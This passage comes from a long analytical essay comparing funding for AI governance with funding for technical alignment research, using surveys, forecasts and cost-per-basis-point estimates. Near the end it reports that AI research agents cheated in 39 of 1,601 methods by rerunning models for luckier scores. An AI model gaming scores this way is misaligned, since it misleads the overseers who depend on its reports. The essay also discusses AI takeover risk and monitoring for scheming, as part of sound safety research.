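If governments manage to slow AI down together, Greenblatt puts the risk at 7%, close to the 9% that Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned participants gave for an enforced pause, although the outcomes differ. The estimates for the alternative are much further apart, at 75% for Greenblatt's Plan E and 21.75% for the participants' "no pause". Much of that gap comes from how the alternatives are defined. Plan E is the worst of five situations, while "no pause" covers everything from a strict domestic law to nothing at all. A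 donor who took 75% as the risk without governance would be comparing success with only the worst kind of failure.

### Could regulation raise the risk?

Participants in the 2023 workshop thought that limiting computation would have a harmful side effect. They put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 51% without limits and 68% with them. They reasoned that if the leading companies can't pull ahead by buying more computing power, others can catch up. More companies at the frontier could mean a fiercer race, with less time for safety. The group that studied this still agreed that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm.

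That 17-point difference comes from a handful of people, and it is hard to reconcile with another of the workshop's forecasts. Participants' median forecast was that 4 developers would be at the frontier when transformative AI arrives, with an upper quartile of 7. Both forecasts could be right if the field narrows sharply after 2030, but it seems more likely that participants were imagining different scenarios.

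Critics of a pause make several other arguments, usually without numbers. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while training was on hold, so companies could make a sudden jump when the pause ended, leaving researchers little time to study the systems in between. Limits in only one country could give the lead to developers elsewhere who take fewer precautions. A pause would also keep safety researchers from experimenting on more advanced models, where the most informative failures may appear.

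In Rosenberg and colleagues' table, neither group's median risk is higher with any policy than without it. This is mild evidence against the idea that regulation backfires on balance. The evidence is slightly stronger than it seems, because participants who saw a new law as a sign of trouble would have raised their risk estimates even if they didn't think the law itself increased the risk.

Harmful side effects would change the formula for the value of a licence. Multiplying *A*, *C* and *R* assumes that a licence companies don't obey leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose instead that when compliance fails, the careful companies still obey, the careless ones take the lead, and the risk rises by 1 point. With the earlier figures of a 50% chance of compliance and a 2-point reduction if companies obey, passing the licence would lower the risk by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or half a point, instead of the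 whole point given by the simple formula. If the chance of compliance were below one in three, passing the licence would raise the risk on average, and so would spending money to get it passed.

The change also affects which work is worth funding. In the licence example, a million dollars removed one basis point of risk if spent on advocacy and two if spent on preparing the enforcement agency. If failed compliance adds a point of risk, advocacy removes only half a basis point. Enforcement work removes three, because it prevents the harm as well as securing the benefit.

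## What do experts and funders say that money for AI policy buys?

Whether a donor should pay for advocacy or for enforcement depends on *m*, how much another dollar increases adoption, compliance or risk reduction. Experts have rated dozens of policy goals and company practices, but the ratings measure approval, and nobody can convert them into a reduction in risk. A few people have estimated the cost of removing a basis point of risk, at figures from about $3 million to more than $1 trillion, but no estimate covers AI policy alone.

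### Why grantmakers disagreed about the goals

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, explained around 2021 why the foundation had struggled to spend money in the field as quickly as it wanted. He said that few people had the right interests and skills, and that nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth paying for. An intermediate goal is narrower than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project.

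After spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with people who had worked in the field for years, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk, and about how a catastrophe would be most likely to happen. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more experienced people and so more opinions.

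The disagreement about speed is enough to make many goals look helpful to some people and harmful to others. Suppose a licensing rule would delay frontier models by a year. Someone who thinks slower progress is safer would count the delay as a benefit, and someone who thinks it would let a careless developer catch up would count it as a harm. They could disagree about whether to fund work on the rule even if they agreed about everything it would make companies do.

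One reader objected that almost nobody had seriously tried to set such goals, and that setting them wasn't very hard. He proposed making sure that the people in charge of AI policy were well equipped to make good decisions in a crisis. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of work on setting goals in private, and that it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already like its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments smarter about AI lacked consensus, though some objectors thought it would be unimportant rather than harmful.

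This is one grantmaker's account of private conversations, so outsiders can't check it. But agreement would have made it easier for him to give money away, so he had little reason to exaggerate the disagreement.

Open Philanthropy mostly funded training, field-building, and research into policy goals. It also funded work toward a few goals that it considered clearly worthwhile. The effect of this spending on risk is even harder to estimate than the effect of a law, because it depends on what the trained people later decide to do.

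### The survey of 53 goals

Open Philanthropy also commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to believe knew about governing AI's long-term risks, and 107 responded. The survey asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. Its example of an intermediate goal, taken from global health, was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

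Respondents could also suggest other goals. They described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity might manage advanced AI well, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe and the date of transformative AI.

The survey's public description covers the method but not the ratings. Readers must ask Rethink Priorities for access to a summary of the results. It expects to approve every request, and it expects readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The survey predates ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, and one of the people behind it later acknowledged that newer readers might notice odd omissions.

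Ratings like these can show a funder whether a grant would be controversial among people who know the field, but not how much risk it would remove. Suppose two respondents feel equally positive about funding work on a licensing law. One thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50% and that $10 million would lower it by one percentage point. The other thinks the risk is 2% and that the money would lower it by 0.01 percentage points. Their ratings would be the same, although the first expects the grant to reduce risk by 100 times as much. Asking each person for their estimate of the total risk wouldn't solve this, because the funder would also need to know what share of that risk they expect the money to remove.

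Averaging the ratings can also hide disagreement. If ten people think a goal would remove five basis points and ten think it would add five, their average rating may be close to neutral, like that of a goal all twenty consider pointless. Given what Muehlhauser heard in his conversations, some of the 53 goals probably divide people this way, so the spread of the ratings matters as much as the average.

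A survey could ask directly how much spending another $10 million on a goal would change the probability of catastrophe by 2100. Many respondents would be guessing, but their guesses would at least be expressed in the same unit, the change in probability per $10 million.

### The survey of 50 company practices

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found much more agreement when it asked experts about the companies that build advanced AI. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (June 2023), reports answers from 51 of the 92 experts they approached. The respondents rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what these companies should do.

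The average was 1.39, about halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. For example, 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The statement that drew the most disagreement, 16.2%, was that companies should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones.

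Unlike Rethink Priorities, Schuett and colleagues published the average for every statement. They also put their data and code online, but withheld demographic details and written comments to protect respondents' identities.

Muehlhauser, who saw little consensus on goals, is one of the 33 participants named in the survey, which found a lot of consensus. His view and the survey's result are compatible. Many of the survey's statements contain qualifiers that make them hard to reject, such as "appropriate" safety restrictions or "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The statements also don't mention what companies would have to give up to adopt a practice. Someone choosing grants has to decide whether a goal is better than the alternatives, which is a harder question than whether a company ought to be careful.

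The agreement scores also can't rank rules by their effect, because the experts were judging what companies should do. Registering large training runs with a government came 43rd of the 50, and telling a government before deploying a powerful model came 46th. Both are close to the licence in the earlier example, but an expert could favour licensing and still see little point in a company notifying a government that has no power to respond. The 53% average score on the White House promises also suggests that companies often won't do what they should.

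The choice of respondents may have affected the result too. The researchers picked people for their expertise and availability, and 11 of the 33 named participants worked at Google DeepMind. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more on average (1.54) than academics (1.16). The company respondents may have understood the dangers better, or their employers may already have been doing much of what the statements recommended.

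### Funding advocacy because few people do

When Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to review work on AI safety, he chose to look at policy advocacy instead of technical research, mainly because advocacy gets much less money. Rethink Priorities' summary of his review mentions quick estimates that putting safety ideas into practice, which includes drafting legislation and briefing officials, gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

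If a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the money already spent, a dollar for advocacy would do more than ten times as much as a dollar for research. But that assumes doubling either kind of work would remove the same share of the risk, and whether it would is the solvability question again.

Dickens thinks neither technical research nor policy is likely to prevent a catastrophe, but he is more optimistic about policy. His reasons are that researchers are clearly nowhere near solving alignment, that the public supports regulation, and that California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. The last two reasons are evidence about *A*, not *R*.

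He also considers whether advocacy might backfire. His research found that peaceful protests increased public support, and he infers that milder kinds of advocacy probably don't backfire either, though he says he has no direct evidence for this. Some people he respects believe that advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why.

### What a basis point costs

Some estimates do have a unit. One model was designed to compare how much good a funder could do by trying to improve powerful institutions, including the Executive Office of the US President. It covered existential risks in general, not only AI.

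A reader named David tried to calculate the cost of reducing the risk, and the answer depended on how long the spending lasted. He took the estimated reduction for the Executive Office to be 0.135 percentage points, or 13.5 basis points. If that required $100 million a year for a century, the total would be $10 billion, or about $740 million per basis point. One of the modellers replied that the estimates assumed a single commitment of $100 million to each institution, with effects over 100 years, which lowers the cost to about $7 million per basis point.

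The modeller confirmed that the estimates implied 100 basis points per billion dollars, or $10 million per basis point, if the figures for each institution were roughly correct. But the team had put more effort into comparing institutions than into the absolute numbers, and the modeller warned readers to take those numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". David still thought the result was quite optimistic.

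In November 2021, a user of a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, asked how much it would be worth paying to remove one basis point of existential risk. Most of the answers describe a funding bar, the highest price someone would pay, rather than what the work costs. If a funder would pay up to $100 million for each basis point and a project can remove one for $10 million, the project is a bargain. The two numbers are easy to confuse because a funder who has already paid for the bargains should be left with projects that cost about as much as the bar.

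The user who asked the question favoured funding projects at $100 million per basis point, and urgent ones at up to $300 million, but leaned against funding projects at $1 billion, though they thought these were worth researching. They worked backwards to these figures from a project that had recently gone from being seen as not worth funding to being seen as worth funding. A year later, the user saw more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them, and worried about other people basing large decisions on them.

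Others in the thread used different methods:

- One person asked how much likelier an existential catastrophe would become if effective altruists lost $2 billion. The answer was an increase from 10% to 10.13%, which implies $154 million per basis point.
- Another assumed that grants aimed at the long-term future were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as good global-health grants, then worked out what that implied. Removing one basis point of extinction risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and saving one through global health costs about $4,250. The result was $34 million to $340 million, by what its author called a wrong method, because it assumes the answer.
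- A third thought that well-directed money could buy a basis point for about $50 million, then lowered this to $25 million. The person had in mind a mixture of alignment research, governance research and building up the field.
- A fourth gave $1 billion as a "very rough gut estimate".

Only the third of these answers mentions AI governance, and it doesn't specify how much of the benefit comes from governance.

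The thread also discussed a much higher figure from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. The figure is for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy used it as a cautious minimum for what a very large amount of money could achieve, and Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

### Jones's economic model

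In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considered the question from the perspective of governments. He modelled a society that can give up some of its income for several years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. In the model, the risk is 1% with no spending, and even unlimited spending can remove only half of it.

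Jones models the effectiveness of spending with one assumption, that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate 50% of the removable risk. The removable risk is half of 1%, so this spending would remove 25 basis points. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so each basis point would cost about $1.2 trillion on average. Because returns diminish, the first reductions would cost less, at about $840 billion per basis point.

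Jones doesn't derive the 50% from evidence about any kind of safety work. To test how much the figure matters, he runs 10 million simulations that vary it randomly between 0 and 99%, and also vary the size of the risk and other inputs. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it is zero, mostly when the risk is small and the spending ineffective.

The model also has only one kind of spending, so it can't be used to work out how to divide money between policy and technical research. Jones discusses policy only at the end of the paper, asking which policies are called for and raising the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

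The January 2025 draft seems to contain a mistake. With the standard inputs, it recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of 158% of one year's GDP, to remove two-thirds of the removable risk. Yet Jones estimates that removing all of that risk would be worth only 60% of one year's GDP. The formula appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. If it counted all ten years of cost, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the model's optimal spending would be zero.

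In the abstract of the draft, Jones called spending at least 1% of GDP "optimal" in most scenarios. In the working-paper version published later that year, Jones wrote that such spending "can be justified".

None of this shows that spending on AI safety is a bad idea, because its value depends almost entirely on how effective it is, which Jones had to assume. By his valuation, removing one basis point of existential risk is worth about $350 billion to Americans alive today. If that reduction costs $1.2 trillion, it costs more than it is worth. If it costs $100 million, as several forum users thought, each dollar returns about $3,500 in benefits.

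### The figures in one unit

The table lists these figures as dollars per basis point. It also includes 80,000 Hours' 2017 assumption that doubling the effort on AI would cut the risk by 1%. "Elicited" means someone stated a judgement when asked, and "modelled" means someone calculated the figure from several inputs, even if those inputs were guesses.

| Source of the figure | What the money pays for | Cost per basis point | How obtained |
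|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | all work on AI risk | $3 million if the doubling happens once, $330 million if it lasts a century | assumed |
| Model of powerful institutions, as intended | improving one institution, all existential risks | $7 million to $10 million | modelled |
| The same model, as David first read it | the same | $740 million | modelled |
| Forum, well-directed money | alignment, governance and building up the field | $25 million to $50 million | elicited |
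| Forum, comparison with global health | grants for the long-term future | $34 million to $340 million | assumed |
| Forum, loss of $2 billion | effective altruists' spending | $154 million | elicited |
| Forum, the questioner's bar | any project | $100 million to $1 billion | elicited |
| Forum, gut estimate | any project | $1 billion | elicited |
| Open Philanthropy | faster response to new pathogens | $20 billion | modelled |
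| Jones | anything that reduces AI risk | $840 billion to $1.2 trillion | assumed |

The highest figure is more than 300,000 times the lowest. Leaving out Jones and the pathogen research reduces the gap to a factor of about 300, but part of the agreement among the remaining figures may come from people in the same community reading each other's numbers. The person who asked the question on the forum thought others had reached similar figures independently, but also that basing many decisions on one person's estimate could create an illusion of agreement.

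The invented licence cost $1 million per basis point through advocacy and $500,000 through enforcement, both lower than any figure in the table. This isn't evidence that policy is a bargain, because the example used made-up inputs. But anyone who makes up similar inputs for a real bill should check whether the result is far below other people's estimates.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much risk a career removes. Suppose a policy expert costs $200,000 a year for 40 years, or $8 million in total. At $10 million per basis point, the career removes 0.8 basis points of risk, and at $1 billion it removes 0.008. Like the solvability scores, these estimates leave out personal fit and timing, and either could matter more than which of the two costs is used.

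The whole field's spending gives another check on these estimates. The best guesses in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, on technical work and governance together. At $10 million per basis point, that would remove 1.8 percentage points of risk in one year. At $1 billion, it would remove about 0.02 points. The first reduction seems implausibly large if the total risk is only a few percent, because a few years of spending at that rate would eliminate it, though returns would diminish long before then. The second is far too small to detect.

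### The claim that governance could cut risk by 5 to 25%

*AI Governance and Policy*, a wiki page, gives a larger and simpler estimate, which it attributes to GovAI. It says governance could reduce existential risk by 5–25% if international coordination succeeds. It links to GovAI but gives no paper, date, sample or method, and there appears to be no published derivation. GovAI's survey of 51 experts can't be the source, because it measured agreement with company practices.

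The page seems to belong to a wiki written entirely by language models. The wiki's creator warns readers that a percentage without a citation might well be a guess by Claude, the Anthropic model that did most of the writing. This sentence has what looks like a citation, which makes it more misleading than a bare percentage. It also appears at a second web address, but that is apparently a copy of the same project, not a second source.

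Even with a derivation, the range of 5–25% would be hard to use, because it could mean a share of the risk or percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the first reading gives a reduction of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but on the second the upper end is larger than the whole risk. The estimate also assumes that coordination succeeds. If the chance of that is 12%, which is what Metaculus forecasters gave a US–China treaty before 2030, the expected reduction on the first reading falls to between 0.06 and 0.3 percentage points.

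The range includes the 17% and 23% differences that Rosenberg and colleagues found for an international safety body. Those figures come from 22 people's answers to a known question, so a donor who wants a number of this kind can start from them instead, though they aren't causal estimates either.

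## Do matching estimates exist for technical alignment?

Donors and job-seekers often cite probabilities for technical alignment research but impressions for governance. Technical alignment does have more published probabilities, but most of them estimate how dangerous AI is rather than how well the research will work. Of the four quantities in the licence example, technical research has a few forecasts of *A*, nothing for *C*, some individuals' guesses at *R*, and no estimate of *m* for technical work alone. It also has experiments that other people can repeat, which policy mostly lacks.

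### Probabilities of catastrophe

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. In 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance to a narrower outcome, that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest, Bates calculated a probability of about 1.6% that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe.

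The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. People who survive under the control of AI systems, for example, are disempowered but not extinct. The estimates also depend on who answered. The summit mostly attracts people who already think the risk is high, and a Metaculus forecaster who gives human extinction a 1% chance will never lose points if it happens.

Bates multiplied a chain of uncertain conditional probabilities and argued that the average result is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For example, if a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 100% or 1%, the average risk is about 26%, but in three cases out of four the risk is 1% or less. With Bates's inputs, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

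These numbers are baselines, like the 10% risk without a licence in the earlier example. If governance and technical alignment each remove a fixed share of the risk, a donor who lowers their risk estimate from 25% to 1.6% should value both about 16 times less, but still won't know which one to fund.

### Will researchers solve alignment in time?

Some forecasts come close to *A*, the probability that researchers find a method that works. On Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% that it will be solved before the creation of "weak" AGI, a less demanding milestone than full AGI. The mean was 4.5%, so a few gave much higher answers. That forecast dates from November 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* also gave a 1% probability that OpenAI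 would announce this for superintelligence alignment by 30 June 2027.

The deadlines explain much of this pessimism. In 2026 the median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027, which leaves little time for anyone to solve the problem and for others to agree that it has been solved. OpenAI could also solve the problem without announcing it, or announce a solution that doesn't work.

Forecasters on the same site gave a 1% chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI and a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Different people answered the two questions, but if the groups overlap much, most forecasters expect people to survive even if the problem isn't solved before weak AGI. Researchers might solve it later, partial methods might be good enough, or the systems might be less dangerous than feared. So even a reliable forecast of whether the problem will be solved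 would be weak evidence of how much the research lowers the risk.

The closest match to *A* is Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), which asks what share of them will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. In March 2025, the median forecast from 25 people was 29.8% and the upper quartile was 49.7%. These are shares of experts, not probabilities, but the upper quartile implies roughly a one-in-four chance that half or more of the experts will be satisfied. By June 2026, there were 37 forecasters and the median had fallen to 19.8%, so that chance is probably lower now.

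Governance has a roughly equivalent question. On Metaculus in the second half of 2025, 34 people gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Like the question about experts, this one requires forecasters to judge a whole field, and the answer depends just as heavily on what "insufficient" means.

### Adoption by companies and the fall in risk

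Nobody appears to have published a forecast of *C*, the probability that companies use a particular alignment method once it works. The nearest is a Metaculus forecast about AI labs in general, in which 51 people gave an 11% chance, as of June 2026, that labs will collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030. Governance has slightly more data, because researchers have scored how fully companies kept their promises to the White House.

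*R* has some numbers for technical alignment, all from individuals. In early 2023, an alignment researcher gave a talk about what a company could do if it were about to build transformative AI and feared that a less careful rival would get there first. The company would use other AI systems to help people check the model's answers. It would also stage situations in which the model seems to have a real chance to do serious harm, to see whether it tries. The researcher later estimated a 10–20% chance of AI takeover if companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed transformative AI within ten years.

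That is the risk left over after the technical work. Calculating *R* also requires the risk without the plan, which the researcher didn't give in the same terms. The researcher thought it plausible that people should aim for an overall risk of about 1%, mainly by slowing development at the end and making much better arguments that a system is safe. Slowing development usually requires an agreement or a law, so part of the reduction from 10% to 1% would come from governance.

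In another estimate, from an online discussion, a researcher guessed that takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on huge amounts of fairly ordinary machine-learning research at the relevant time. Someone replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the methods would tend to work or fail together. For example, three methods that each halve the risk would cut it from 50% to about 6% if they failed independently, but only to 25%, the same as one method alone, if they all failed in the same situations.

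The guess also assumes that someone supplies the time and money for huge amounts of research, so it combines technical work with governance, as Greenblatt's plans do.

The governance estimates of *R* are better founded by comparison, because 22 people answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out which events would matter most to AI risk in general. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions whose answers would make the interviewees revise their views significantly. They measured how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. As with the conditional forecasts of policies, a high score doesn't mean that causing the event would lower the risk.

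### What one more researcher adds

Estimates of *m* for technical work usually start from a guess about the whole field. One calculation started from a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster that misalignment would otherwise cause, then divided this by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, while a job-seeker needs to know the contribution of one more person. With diminishing returns, 500 people have well over half the chance that 1,000 people have.

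A model posted on a forum for effective altruists in 2023 estimates how much one more career in AI safety would lower the probability of existential catastrophe. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that 100,000 would be ideal, and that going from nobody to the ideal number would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. One more career then lowers the risk by 49 microdooms, or 49 in a million, which is about half a basis point.

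The same post has another version in which the 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. That is about six times the first version's 49, almost entirely because 286 is for an average person and 49 is for an additional one. With logarithmic returns, the first version also implies that the 350 people have lowered the risk by about 10 points.

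A third version assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, which gives 10 microdooms per career. If a career costs $8 million, as in the earlier example, lowering the risk by one basis point costs about $16 million at 49 microdooms per career and about $80 million at 10. Both costs are within the range of the forum estimates in the previous section.

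These figures are out of date because the field has grown. With 3,000 people, which fits 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand", and everything else unchanged, the first version gives about 6 microdooms per career, or about $140 million per basis point. Wiblin's 1% per doubling came to about 3 microdooms per career. A bigger problem for comparing the two fields is that the model counts all AI safety professionals, so it has no separate figure for technical researchers. The calculation that isolates alignment research gives only an average.

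### A survey of 105 research areas

The most systematic attempt to rate technical work comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 of them responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew, then said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

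- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These are the six areas with the highest scores.

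| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new capabilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
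| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order at the top is sensitive to individual ratings. Forecasting would have dropped from first place to third if one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 4. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and they describe the results as directional.

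Most of the leading areas measure danger instead of removing it. A test that detects scheming lowers the risk only if somebody fixes the model or holds it back, and a company or regulator makes that decision. Research on making models trustworthy scored lower on tractability. Eight raters gave eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, an average of 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability.

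The two statements are closer to *R* and *m* than anything in the surveys of policy goals. The importance statement, like *R*, is conditional on the research succeeding and people implementing it. The tractability statement is about what additional funding would achieve. But the scores measure agreement, so they can't be converted into a reduction in risk per dollar, and neither can Rethink Priorities' ratings.

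O'Brien and colleagues also specified the outcome and the amount of money, whereas Rethink Priorities asked how people would feel about funding a goal. Respondents to the O'Brien survey rated research areas they knew, often the ones they worked in, which may be why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. Each area received about five assessments on average, while the GovAI survey asked all its respondents about every company practice.

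Neither statement allows for the possibility that research does harm, although harm was central to grantmakers' disagreements about policy. One respondent did worry that forecasting new capabilities would also help people develop them.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so their scores can't be used to compare a research area with a policy goal. The organisers of the 2026 summit included both in one list of 14 sub-fields and asked respondents to choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of 58 respondents. The answers depend on how much money each sub-field already has and on who was invited. One critic of the attendee list thought the summit selected people with similar beliefs and then gave them memos arguing for some of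 the priorities they voted for. An organiser replied that this influence was real but smaller than the critic suggested.

### Experiments that other people can repeat

Technical researchers can train a model with a new method, compare it with a copy that did not receive that training, and publish the code so that others can repeat the comparison. Governance researchers cannot test a national law this way, because they have no identical country without the law to compare against.

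Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used such experiments to test whether AI agents can do alignment research themselves. They built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

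Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and failing to improve on any one of them gave a score of zero. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

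For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On the seven failures those ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it.

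These results don't give a probability that alignment will succeed. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have benchmarks, and they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The failures most likely to cause a catastrophe may have no benchmarks, because they are new or too rare to show up in tests.

The complete setup also closed only part of the gap, 23% and 29% in two comparisons on sycophancy. Nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of a takeover, so a donor can't turn these percentages into an *R*.

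A test on a much stronger model has the same limits. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score to 65% in an audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agents nearly matched the company, but only on the behaviours that the audit measures.

Scores can also mislead. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that reran the same model hoping for a luckier result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, that automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developers would then be confident in flawed research, and a forecast that resolves on a company's announcement or on experts' opinions would resolve as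 a success.

### The four quantities side by side

The last column names the section where the governance figures appear.

| Quantity | Technical alignment | AI governance | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, adoption (for research, a method that works) | Exists, weak: 1% on two questions about solving alignment (212 and 218 forecasters); about 25% implied chance that half of experts are satisfied in 2029 (25 forecasters) | Exists, fair: 21% for a US federal rule in 2026 (820 forecasters); 12% for a US–China treaty before 2030 (31 forecasters) | "How likely do forecasters think binding national rules on frontier AI are?" and "How likely do forecasters think an international agreement is?" |
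| *C*, compliance (for research, use by companies) | Empty | Partial, weak: average score of 53% on voluntary promises (16 companies); no forecast for a binding rule | "What would a number for the success of AI governance measure?" |
| *R*, risk reduction | Exists, poor: one researcher's guess of a fall from 50% to 5%; another's 10–20% risk remaining after a technical plan | Exists, weak: risk 0% to 59% lower in worlds with a policy than without it (22 people), not a causal effect | "How far would governance lower the risk if it succeeded?" |
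| *m*, marginal lift | Empty for technical work alone; 10 to 49 microdooms per career for AI safety as a whole, poor | Empty for policy alone; $3 million to more than $1 trillion per basis point for broader work, poor | "What do experts and funders say that money for AI policy buys?" |

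## Does the mismatch distort the choice between the two?

The mismatch can distort the choice, but it has probably decided few people's choices so far. People who publish probabilities in favour of one field mostly chose it on other grounds. The figures are still a bad guide for anyone who takes them at face value, because which field ranks higher depends on quantities that almost nobody has estimated.

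The argument that the mismatch distorts the choice has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People choosing between technical alignment and governance compare the probabilities they can find for each.
2. Those probabilities measure different things.
3. So the ranking they arrive at is unreliable, and someone who follows it may pick the wrong field.

### Do people choose by the numbers?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that the AI safety field spends too little effort talking to policymakers. It cites Greenblatt's estimates that the takeover risk is about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%. A footnote adds that he has since raised the Plan A figure to 19%, which makes the reduction 58%.

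That revision cut the estimated benefit by nearly a third but left the post's conclusion unchanged. The author writes that the exact numbers aren't the point. The case rests mainly on experience, including the claim that most people who organise AI summits or work on AI at the UN have never discussed catastrophic risk.

Dickens was even more open about having decided to give to policy before he built his model. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), he used what he called "made-up numbers" to estimate that a donation to policy did about three times as much good as one to technical research. If the model had shown technical research doing more good, he would have changed the model, though he would have changed his mind if no reasonable inputs could make policy the better choice.

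The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for technical alignment research, made a similar move in 2023. MIRI (2024) now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thinks alignment research is "very unlikely" to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, but gives no probability. A forum post, *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance*, instead argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable and that outsiders can't study the most advanced models. 80,000 Hours also gave no probabilities when it moved governance to the top of its career list.

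Loose comparisons can also favour technical work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called muddling through on alignment "in some sense a terrible plan" but possibly all we have. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* objects that controllable superintelligence is far more speculative than superintelligence itself.

So people do compare the fields, but mostly by impression, and they tend to cite figures afterwards as support. This evidence comes only from people who explained their reasoning in public, so it would miss someone who saw a 1% forecast and quietly gave up on alignment research.

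### What a low probability implies about extra effort

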